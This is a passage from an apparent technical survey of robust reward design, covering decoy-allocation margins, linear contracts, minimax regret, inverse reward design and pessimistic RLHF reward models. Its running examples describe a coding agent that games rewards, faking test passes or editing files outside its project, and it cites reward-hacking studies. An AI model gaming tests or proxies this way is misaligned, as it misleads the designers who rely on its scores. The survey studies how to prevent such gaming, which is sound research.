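Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, look for the largest margin that a limited budget allows. Their main application is network security, where a defender places decoy targets in a network and an attacker plans a route to whatever looks most valuable. The defender decides how valuable each decoy looks, within a total budget, and earns a reward of 1 when the attacker reaches a decoy.

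In a small example, the attacker can reach a real target worth 3, or pass a decoy on the way to a second real target worth 2. With a budget of 1, the defender can only create a tie, and earns 1 or 0 depending on how the attacker breaks it. With a budget of 1.5, putting all of it on the decoy makes the attacker prefer that route by 0.5.

With several decoys, an allocation x lists the amount placed on each. Its margin is the largest c such that the attacker's policy remains a best response after any change to x whose total size is at most c. The robust solution is the allocation with the largest margin among those that achieve the defender's best payoff under optimistic tie-breaking. If that margin is positive, it protects the defender against three kinds of uncertainty:

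- **Ties.** The defender gets the same payoff however the attacker breaks them.
- **Misperception.** The payoff also stays the same if the attacker misjudges the decoys by less than c in total.
- **Imperfect optimization.** If the attacker falls up to δ short of its best payoff, the defender loses at most a fraction δ/b, where b is the gap between the attacker's best deterministic policies and the next best.

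To compute this solution, the designer first solves the ordinary problem to find the best payoff, then maximizes c while holding that payoff fixed. Because the allocations that produce a given policy form a convex set, the designer only has to check an increase and a decrease of c at each decoy, not every possible change to x, which would be impossible. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers handle. Wu and colleagues solved it on a laptop in 10 to 20 rounds, each taking between 0.2 seconds and about six minutes.

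A robust solution exists exactly when the defender can achieve the best optimistic payoff without using the whole budget. The defender must also meet this condition to secure that payoff when the attacker breaks ties against it. Both results assume that the defender values only reaching the states where it places rewards. If the defender cares which of two routes the attacker takes to the same reward, no amount placed there can break a tie between them. For general utilities, Wu and colleagues measure the margin over the whole reward function but leave open the question of when a solution exists.

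They compared the robust solution with an ordinary optimal one in three environments. "Slight noise" means entropy regularization with a weight of 0.001:

| Environment | Promised payoff | Worst result at a near-tie: ordinary / robust | With slight noise: ordinary / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-by-6 grid | 0.433 | 0.398 / 0.433 | 0.324 / 0.433 |
| 10-by-10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 / 0.495 | 0.495 / 0.495 |
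| Attack graph | 0.655 | 0.248 / 0.655 | 0.446 / 0.655 |

In the attack graph, the ordinary solution spent 1.2 of a budget of 4 and the robust one spent all of it. The margin appears to have no downside in these results because the defender's payoff doesn't count spending.

The protection has limits. On the larger grid, when the noise was 100 times as strong, the robust solution earned 0.001, while a defender who knew the noise level could have earned 0.194. The method also never lowers the promised payoff to gain a larger margin. Suppose the coding agent's designer has a penalty budget of 8.02. By the same criterion, the designer would choose penalties of 5.01 and 3.01, although an agent that falls 0.2 short could lower utility to −20, as before. Putting the whole budget on B would leave the agent on hack A, but utility could then fall only to about −10.2.

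### Models of noisy choice

A designer who knows roughly how an agent errs can do better than prepare for every small error. The standard model of such errors is quantal response, the softmax rule with noise level λ. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses a rationality coefficient in place of 1/λ. When the coefficient is zero, the follower ignores the leader, and as it grows, the follower's behavior approaches a best response.

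If honest work beats each of n hacks by m, the agent works honestly with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{-m/\lambda}}.$$

Reaching 95% requires a margin of λ ln(19n), or about 3.6λ for two hacks and 9.9λ for a thousand. A designer who doubles the noise estimate must therefore double the margin.

Under this model, the designer should also consider how much harm each hack does, which the largest-margin solution leaves out. With λ = 1, penalties of 6 and 4 gave the designer an average utility of −2.9. Hack B does twice as much damage as hack A, and moving 0.4 of the penalty from A to B raises the average to about −2.5.

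### Designing for short-sighted people

People's errors are often systematic rather than random. *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* (Yu and Ho, 2022) describes these errors with a function d(t), the weight an agent gives to a reward t steps away. A short-sighted agent ignores rewards more than τ steps away. A present-biased agent uses d(t) = 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1 and time in days, this agent prefers $11 in 101 days to $10 in 100 days, but prefers $10 now to $11 tomorrow.

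Yu and Ho prove that a designer who treats a short-sighted agent as a standard one can lose almost all the achievable utility. For example, if the designer puts the whole budget into a bonus at the end of a ten-step path, an agent that looks only two steps ahead sees no reason to start, whereas smaller bonuses along the way might have drawn it to the end.

The designer can influence the agent in two ways. The first is to change the rewards in advance. Finding the optimal changes is NP-hard, but the designer can approximate the agent's choice with a softmax and improve the rewards using gradients. The second is to offer a payment when the agent chooses. The smallest payment that works is the difference between the value the agent assigns to its preferred action and the value it assigns to the action the designer wants. If the budget only has to hold on average and the agent breaks ties in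 the designer's favor, choosing where to pay becomes a linear program.

Yu and Ho tested both methods on 300 online workers, who moved around a 10-by-10 grid collecting points but could see rewards only one, two or three squares away. Compared with an unmodified game, changing the rewards raised the average result by 142.9 points at a cost of 73.7, and payments at the moment of choice raised it by 119.2 at a cost of 50.3. A designer would leave this game unmodified for a standard agent, because the workers and the designer wanted the same points.

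The short-sighted model predicted only 54% of moves in the baseline and in the games with changed rewards, and 69% in the games with payments. So a design can help even when its model of the agent is often wrong. But the researchers had caused the short-sightedness by hiding part of the grid, so they knew its form and extent in advance.

A designer who doesn't fully know the agent may be able to learn about it. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a leader tries different strategies on a follower and estimates the follower's reward from its responses. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) uses Bayesian learning to estimate what an agent wrongly believes about its environment. These methods work best when the agent doesn't anticipate how the designer will use its responses. They also can't reveal a hack the agent hasn't discovered yet.

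### Carroll's linear contracts

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) shows how a designer can guard against actions that the agent might take but the designer doesn't know about. In the model, the designer hires an agent and sees only the output y, which is never negative. Each action has a cost to the agent and produces a probability distribution over outputs. The designer knows some of the available actions, but there may be any number of others. A contract w(y) sets the pay for each output and can't be negative. The designer wants to maximize expected output minus expected pay in the worst case. Carroll proves that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one, w(y) = αy, which gives the agent a fixed share α of the output.

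Suppose the agent gets one-third of the output, and some known action would earn the agent 400 after costs. Any unknown action the agent prefers must also earn it at least 400 after costs. The designer keeps twice what the agent is paid, and so gets at least 800 whichever action the agent takes.

The proof that no other contract does better has four steps:

1. Take any contract w. For every action the agent might have, plot expected output horizontally and expected pay vertically. The possible points fill the convex hull of the curve w(y).
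2. The agent accepts only points where the pay is at least what the best known action earns after costs. Let Q be the acceptable point with the lowest profit for the designer. Apart from some special cases, Q is on the boundary of the hull.
3. Draw the straight line that touches the hull at Q, and treat it as a new contract. It pays at least as much as w at every output, so the agent's known actions still earn at least as much. Along the line, the designer's profit rises with the agent's pay, so it can't fall below its level at Q.
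4. Remove any fixed payment from the new contract. This saves money without changing the agent's choice, and leaves a linear contract.

For example, suppose the only known productive action yields an average output of 100 at a cost of 25. The guarantee is (1 − α)(100 − 25/α), which is highest at α = √(25/100) = 0.5.

| Agent's share | Profit if the agent has no unknown actions | Guaranteed profit |
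|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 0 |
| 30% | 70 | 11.7 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 16.7 |

A bonus can guarantee the designer less than the 50% share does. If the known action yields 60 or 140 with equal probability, and the designer pays 50 whenever output is at least 60, the designer again earns 50 when only this action is available. But the agent may also have a free action that yields 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. The agent would prefer it, and the designer's profit would fall to about 5, because output would average just over 30 and pay about 25. With the 50% share, a free action has to yield at least 50 on average to attract the agent, so the designer earns at least 25.

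### What the guarantee requires

The argument fails if the agent can gain enough from an action beyond being paid. Carroll gives the example of an agent who might steal all the output. Without the rule against negative pay, the designer could do better by selling the whole output to the agent for a fixed price.

The most important condition for reward design is that the designer rewards the same output it values. Suppose the designer pays the agent half of a measured score. The known action costs the agent 25, scores 100, and is worth 100 to the designer. The agent also has a free action that scores 100 but is worth −200 to the designer. The agent takes the free action because it earns 50 instead of 25, and the designer is left with −250. The fixed share ties the agent's pay to the score, but the score isn't tied to the true value. Carroll extends the theorem to contracts that use several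 measurements, but output has to be one of them.

Part of the guarantee still holds if the designer can limit how far an action's true value falls below its score. If the true value of every action averages at most 10 less than its score, the guaranteed profit falls from 25 to 15. A minimum level for the attributes that a proxy omits can provide such a limit. The designer of the coding agent has no such minimum to rely on, because the designer can learn little from passed tests about how much damage faked answers can do.

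Carroll's designer also has to pay for the incentive, while a numerical reward for a trained model usually costs nothing, so its designer doesn't need to limit the reward to a share of the true utility. The best reward for a perfect optimizer is the true utility, though, as before, it is difficult to write down.

### What each approach needs and gives up

| Approach | What the designer must know | What it gives up |
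|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | The unwanted options and how far the agent may fall short | Budget, or closeness to the original reward |
| Largest margin (Wu and colleagues) | The agent's MDP and its original reward | Unspent budget, but none of the promised payoff |
| Quantal response | The agent's rewards and its level of noise | Little if the noise estimate is right |
| Short-sighted or present-biased model (Yu and Ho) | The form and strength of the bias | The cost of the incentives, and possibly nearly everything if the model is wrong |
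| Linear contract (Carroll) | One worthwhile action, and a measure of true output | A share of output, 25 in the example if there are no unknown actions |

Of these, only the linear contract is designed for unknown actions, and it requires the least information about the agent. But it does require a measure of what the designer really values.

### Can a design be too cautious?

A designer who prepares for the worst may pay a lot to protect against something unlikely. In the example, raising the share from 25% to 30% costs 5 if there are no unknown actions and adds 11.7 to the guarantee. Going from 30% to 50% costs another 20 and adds only 13.3.

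Suppose the only danger is a free action that yields an output of 1. With a 25% share, the agent earns nothing from real work after costs, so it takes the free action. A 30% share prevents this, and is better on average than 25% if the chance of such an action is above about 7%. The 50% share is never best here, although it has the highest guarantee. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a related result, in which the worst-case shortfall of linear contracts from the optimal contract grows linearly with the number of actions.

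The worst case is arguably less extreme than it sounds. Carroll shows that the guarantee is the same even if the agent has at most one unknown action, and that a linear contract remains optimal if the designer knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that choosing at random between linear contracts gives a strictly higher guarantee whenever the best single contract pays a positive share. This helps only if the agent's worst-case set of actions can't depend on which contract the designer draws.

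A designer with good estimates of the probabilities should use them, and *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2019) presents robust models as a complement to Bayesian ones. But there may be no sensible estimate for a hack that nobody has thought of, so the set of possible agents needs some other limit. If the coding agent might have a hack that earns an arbitrarily high reward, no list of penalties guarantees anything, and the best worst-case choice may be not to run the agent. If the scoring system can never award a hack more than 10, a bonus that raises the reward for honest work to 12 guarantees that honest work earns at least 2 more than any hack, provided that no hack can pass for honest work.

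## How should a designer choose when unsure of their own utility?

Suppose a coding agent sometimes edits files outside its own project. Unlike the designer in the previous section, this designer can predict how the agent will respond to a penalty on such edits, but doesn't know whether the edits do any harm. They may save everyone time, or they may break other teams' software. The designer therefore has two candidate utilities, U₁ and U₂, and can choose among three penalties:

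| Penalty | Agent's response | U₁ (edits are useful) | U₂ (edits do damage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Edits outside files freely | 10 | −20 |
| Moderate | Edits them only when it helps a lot | 9 | 5 |
| Heavy | Never edits them | 6 | 6 |

The heavy penalty is worth 6 either way, because the candidates disagree only about outside edits and the agent then makes none.

### Three ways to choose

Write π(r) for the agent's response to the reward r, and Uₖ for candidate k. A designer who cares about worst-case utility solves

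$$\max_r\;\min_k\; U_k(\pi(r)).$$

A designer who uses minimax regret compares each result with the best one that any available reward could have produced under the same candidate:

$$\min_r\;\max_k\;\Big[\max_{r'} U_k(\pi(r')) - U_k(\pi(r))\Big].$$

A designer who can give each candidate a probability pₖ may instead maximize expected utility:

$$\max_r\;\sum_k p_k\, U_k(\pi(r)).$$

In the example, let p be the probability of U₂.

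| Penalty | Worst-case utility | Regret under U₁ / U₂ | Largest regret | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | 0 / 26 | 26 | 10 − 30p |
| Moderate | 5 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 9 − 4p |
| Heavy | 6 | 4 / 0 | 4 | 6 |

Worst-case utility favors the heavy penalty, and minimax regret favors the moderate one. The heavy penalty guarantees 1 more than the moderate one, but yields 3 less if the edits are useful. Expected utility favors no penalty if p is below 1/26 (about 4%), the heavy penalty if p is above 3/4, and the moderate penalty in between. A designer who knows only that p is between 5% and 70% can therefore still maximize expected utility by choosing the moderate penalty.

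Worst-case utility also depends on where each candidate's zero lies. If the designer adds 10 to every value of U₂, the values become −10, 15 and 16. The differences between the penalties stay the same, but the moderate penalty now has the best worst case, 9. The choices under the other two criteria don't change, because those criteria depend only on differences within each candidate. They do depend on scale. If the original values of U₂ were ten times as large, the moderate penalty's largest regret would be 10, and the heavy penalty would be the minimax-regret choice.

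*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2004) proposes minimax regret for a similar bilevel problem, in which a designer writes the rules of an auction or another game and self-interested players respond. How good an outcome is depends on the players' preferences, but the designer knows only which preferences are possible.

### Regret over a whole reward function

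In an MDP, the designer may be unsure about the reward for every action in every state. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) assume the designer can at least give bounds, such as "between −5 and 2". They compute the policy directly, without a separate agent, so they compare it with every possible policy instead of only those that some reward would induce.

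They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f(s, a), the discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action taken now and again two steps later counts as 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The policy's value is then r · f, the sum of each reward times its frequency. If ℛ is the set of rewards that fit the bounds, they define regret in three stages:

$$R(f, r) = \max_g\,(r\cdot g - r\cdot f), \qquad MR(f) = \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} R(f,r), \qquad MMR = \min_f MR(f).$$

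R is the loss from using policy f instead of the best policy g when the reward is r. MR is f's largest loss over all feasible rewards, and MMR is the smallest MR that any policy achieves. If MMR is 3, the policy that achieves it is within 3 of optimal for every feasible reward.

With a short list of candidate rewards and known transitions, this is easy. The designer solves the MDP for each candidate, then finds the best compromise with one linear program. But bounds on 50 separate rewards define a box with 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵, and any corner could be the worst case. Regan and Boutilier therefore build up the list of dangerous rewards gradually:

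1. Find the policy with the smallest largest regret over the rewards on the current list. This takes a linear program.
2. Find the feasible reward that gives this policy the most regret. This takes a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state.
3. If that regret is higher than the figure from step 1, add the reward to the list and repeat. Otherwise, the policy is optimal.

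For the three penalties, the method starts with only U₁ on the list and selects the option of no penalty. That option has a regret of 26 under U₂, so the method adds U₂ to the list. The best choice is now the moderate penalty, whose regret is at most 1 under every candidate utility, so the search ends.

Step 2 is the slow part. Regan and Boutilier made the computation much faster by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, and the average error in minimax regret stayed well under 10%. They could not work backward one step at a time, because the imagined opponent could then choose a different reward at each step, while the designer has only one true reward.

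### Choosing the next question

A designer who finds the remaining regret too high can think harder about some of the rewards. Regan and Boutilier use questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current bounds, so either answer halves the interval.

One way to choose a question is to ask about the reward with the widest interval. The preferred rule multiplies each interval's width by how often the current policy or the opponent's best alternative takes the corresponding action, whichever is higher, and selects the reward with the largest product. Suppose one reward is uncertain by 10 but its action has a frequency of only 0.1 under both policies, while another is uncertain by 4 and its action has a frequency of 2 under one of them. The products are 1 and 8, so the rule selects the second. If neither policy ever takes an action,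 learning its reward can't reduce the current regret.

These rules were tested on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. With the preferred rule, regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50, though proving this took longer. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. Asking about the widest interval narrowed them to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. The designer can therefore leave most of the reward function vague if the vague parts don't affect the choice of policy.

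Choosing questions by regret also worked better than choosing them by worst-case utility. After the first few questions, it even gave higher worst-case utility, because the questions covered rewards that mattered more. In a task of dividing computing resources between two servers, it reduced regret almost to zero after 200 questions, and its questions covered only 12% of the 900 rewards. Questions chosen by worst-case utility covered 68%.

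All the answers came from a program that knew the true reward and never made a mistake. Real designers may confuse the reward for an action with the value of what it leads to. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge this problem but don't solve it.

### How hard is it to compute?

Finding the minimax-regret policy under bounds like these is NP-hard. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2011) credits this result to Xu and Mannor. Oh and Kim's algorithm first lists every policy that is optimal for some feasible reward, since the opponent's best alternative is always one of these. Each such policy is optimal in its own region of the reward space, and the algorithm finds them by crossing from one region to the next. It ran orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method, but the number of regions can be enormous.

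*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) calculates regret step by step and also allows for uncertain transitions. The regret of a policy is the loss from its next action, assuming optimal behavior afterward, plus the average regret from the state that follows. The method is exact if the uncertain quantities at different states are independent. If one unknown affects many states, as the harm from outside edits would, greater accuracy takes more computing time.

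Newer work suggests that no algorithm will solve the general problem efficiently. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that one version, with uncertain transitions and policies that can't randomize or use memory, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, like bilevel integer programming. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) returns to a finite list of candidate MDPs, which may differ in their rewards, and looks for small sets of policies that keep regret low.

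### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) infer a set of candidate utilities from the reward the designer has already written. In their example, the designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and doesn't think of lava. The designer tested the reward only where there was no lava, so it contains no information about lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava anyway, because the reward doesn't penalize it.

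They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the training environment. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer writes the weights w̃ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}.$$

φ̃ is the average feature vector of the robot's behavior when it optimizes w̃ in the training environment, so w · φ̃ is the true utility of that behavior. Z(w) sums the same expression over every reward the designer could have written. The formula is the softmax rule applied to the designer instead of the agent, and β (here unrelated to KL regularization) measures how well the designer solves the bilevel problem. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into probabilities for the true weights.

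Suppose half the possible rewards would make the robot take a dirt path in training and half a grass path, and the designer wrote one that leads to the dirt path. If dirt is really worth 1 more than grass, the designer writes a reward that leads to dirt with probability e^β/(e^β + 1), which is 0.73 for β = 1 and 0.95 for β = 3. If grass is worth 1 more, the probability is 0.27 for β = 1 and 0.05 for β = 3. The written reward is therefore evidence that the designer prefers dirt. But no behavior in training involves lava, so the written reward is equally likely under two candidate true rewards that differ only in the value of lava, and the robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was before.

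### Planning cautiously

This uncertainty has no effect if the robot maximizes expected utility without learning anything further, because that is the same as using the average weights. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. A shortcut takes 5 steps and crosses one square of lava, while the detour takes 9 steps and avoids it. If there is a 20% chance that the lava adds a further −10 and an 80% chance that it adds nothing, the shortcut has an expected value of −7 and the detour −9, so the robot drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample a set of possible weights and have the robot choose the path with the best worst case. The worst case is −15 for the shortcut and −9 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

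They compared two versions of this rule, one that finds the worst weights for the whole path and one that finds the worst weights separately at each step. The second lets the imagined opponent change the weights from step to step, which Regan and Boutilier wanted to avoid, but it worked much better here. With a limited sample, the second version only needs each kind of terrain to be penalized by at least one sampled set of weights, while the first needs a single set that penalizes all of them.

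Because worst-case choices depend on the zero point, the researchers also had to choose where to set it. When they set the starting state's value to zero, the robot tended to stay put if it was very unsure. Comparing each path with typical behavior in training worked best, though they expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

In the main experiments, a robot trained on a grid of 70% dirt and 30% grass, then moved to grids with 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took its reward literally. It also handled a test of reward hacking, in which two sensors agreed in training but disagreed about lava, by going to a target that both sensors recognized. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 raw measurements per square and had no feature for lava. It still did well when the reward was a direct function of those measurements, but much worse when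 a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The researchers used a program to generate all the rewards, so the experiments don't test whether real designers make the kind of errors the method assumes.

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Minimax regret counts missed gains as well as losses. If an unknown object is worth between −5 and 20 and leaving it alone is worth 0, a robot using the worst-case rule leaves it alone, while one using minimax regret risks losing 5 to avoid missing 20. If the object could be worth as little as −100, the robot leaves it alone under either rule.

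### Proposing the hard cases

If the designer is available, the system can ask about unfamiliar cases instead of avoiding them. *Inverse Reward Design* recommends such questions, and later work made them easier to answer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, then combines them using the same kind of inference. This took designers 25.7% less time than writing one reward for all the environments, and the combined reward led to 43.6% less regret on average.

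In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the system keep a set of possible true rewards and choose the next environment as the one where a new reward from the designer should narrow that set the most. The designer looks at how the current reward performs there and revises it, and the process repeats.

They tested this method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. With simulated designers, it reduced regret faster than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded roads. The useful cases often looked easy, such as a nearly empty road on which the current reward made the car crash. In a study with 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution, the method also led to the fewest violations, such as collisions or driving off the road. In some of the most informative cases, the car broke no explicit rule but passed uncomfortably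 close to another car.

He and Dragan's method selects questions that give information about the reward, while Regan and Boutilier's selects questions that affect the decision. Regan and Boutilier's results suggest that this difference may matter, since a designer can reach zero regret while much of the reward remains unknown. He and Dragan's method also requires a simulator and a realistic set of possible environments.

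### Pessimism about reward models

Designers of language models can represent uncertainty about utility by training several reward models on the same human judgments. Where the models disagree about an answer, the designer can lower its score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of doing this are special cases or approximations of one formula:

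$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The expectation is over the possible rewards for one answer. The result approaches the average reward for large β and the minimum for small β, so lowering β moves the designer from expected utility toward the worst case. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 3 and the other two score it at −2. The average is 2. The formula gives 1.78 for β = 10, −0.42 for β = 1 and −1.60 for β = 0.25.

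A popular shortcut is to subtract the variance divided by 2β from the average score. This is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution, but here it gives −6 for β = 0.25, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues warn that pessimism helps only if disagreement reflects real uncertainty. If all ten models overrate the same answer, the designer sees no disagreement and makes no correction.

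Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a different sign of uncertainty. A language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the best, so a larger N means stronger optimization. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract its prediction error from each answer's score. This reverses the novelty bonuses that helped the agent in the corridors, because unfamiliar answers now lose reward. The table gives the accuracy at the best N and at N = 512:

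| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution reduced the damage from heavy optimization on all three tests, although the small network had trained only on GSM8K. But on the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. The gains there may be better evidence of how poor the reward model was than of how to use an uncertain one.

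Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model. They retrain it to give low scores, relative to a reference policy's answers, to the answers it would currently select, while still fitting the human judgments. On a summarization task, this raised the share of selected summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy they trained on this reward model without any KL penalty also performed well, despite moving far from its starting point. Too much pessimism would make the method reject good answers, so the fit to human judgments has to limit the pessimism.

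Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define the candidates by their correlation ρ with the proxy. The designer measures this correlation on the behavior of a reference policy, and the trained policy maximizes the worst case over every reward that fits. Let P be how far the new policy raises the average proxy reward, in standard deviations, and let χ² measure how much its behavior differs from that of the reference policy. In the same units, true utility then improves by at least

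$$\rho P - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}.$$

With P = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed change is 0.2 if ρ is 0.8 and −0.2 if ρ is 0.6. So whether a given gain in the proxy is safe depends on the correlation, which the designer usually has to guess. The guarantee also requires that the policy never do anything the reference policy never does. In several simulated tasks, including the traffic and pandemic tasks of Pan and colleagues, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that only penalized distance from the reference policy.

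### Regret during training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies regret to environments instead of utilities. It studies agents like the one that ran past the coin in CoinRun. If cheese lies in the corner of nearly every training maze, an agent that always goes to the corner loses very little on average, but its regret is high in a maze with the cheese elsewhere. The paper's training method searches for mazes where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on those.

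They prove that any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible policy for any mix of the mazes. The agent sees which maze it is in, so some policy has zero regret in all of them, and any policy within ε of the optimum has regret of at most ε in each. Ordinary training has no such guarantee if the informative mazes, those with the cheese away from the corner, are rare enough. In the experiment, ordinary training needed about 10% of mazes to be informative, while every regret-based method worked with 1%.

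Regret is hard to measure, however, because the designer has to know how well the best policy would do. One regret-based method estimated the best policy's performance from the agent's own past scores, and it did worse than ordinary training in a more complex task with keys and chests. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes, so it helps when the agent may learn the wrong goal but not when the designer is unsure what the goal should be.

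### Where the criteria fail

Minimax regret can change its recommendation when the designer adds an option that is then rejected. Suppose a fourth reward would make the agent spend most of its time checking other teams' files for damage, with a utility of −10 under U₁ and 12 under U₂. Its largest regret is 20, so the designer rejects it. But it raises the best possible result under U₂ from 6 to 12, which raises the largest regret to 7 for the moderate penalty and 6 for the heavy one. Minimax regret now favors the heavy penalty, although the original three rewards are unchanged. Comparing with every possible policy, as Regan and Boutilier do, avoids relying on an arbitrary list, but it may count as regret the failure to achieve results that no available reward could produce.

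Worst-case utility has the opposite weakness, because it ignores what the designer gives up. Suppose the designer can also choose not to run the agent, which is worth 0 under every candidate, and there is a third candidate under which running it is worth −1 whatever the penalty. A designer using the worst-case rule would then leave the agent off, giving up a gain of 9 or 5 to avoid a loss of 1. A designer using minimax regret would still choose the moderate penalty, and would switch the agent off only if the loss under the third candidate were above 10.

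The worst-case rule may also fail to distinguish between penalties when one candidate utility scores them all very low. If a candidate gives all three penalties a score of −50, they all have the same worst case, and the rule no longer excludes even having no penalty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this problem in training, where an agent that maximizes its worst-case score can still learn the wrong goal if some environments allow only low scores.

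None of the criteria helps if the true utility is not among the candidates. Suppose the heavy penalty makes the agent copy outside files into its own project, where they expose customers' passwords, and the true utilities of the three penalties are 8, 7 and −40. Both candidates rate the heavy penalty at 6, so the designer who chose it for safety gets the worst result. The guarantee from Liu and colleagues likewise requires the true reward to be in their set. A version of their method that assumed the reward was a weighted sum of known features lost much of its advantage when the true reward used a feature missing from training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn about describing terrain by its color values, because probably no weighted sum of those values would match what the designer wants.

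The designer has to add the specific consideration that was missing. Adding every conceivable utility to the set doesn't work, because every option would then score badly under some utility, and the worst-case rule would select inaction or nothing at all. He and Dragan's method lets the designer add the missing feature partway through the design process and reinterpret all the earlier rewards with it included, but the designer must first see a case where the omission is noticeable.
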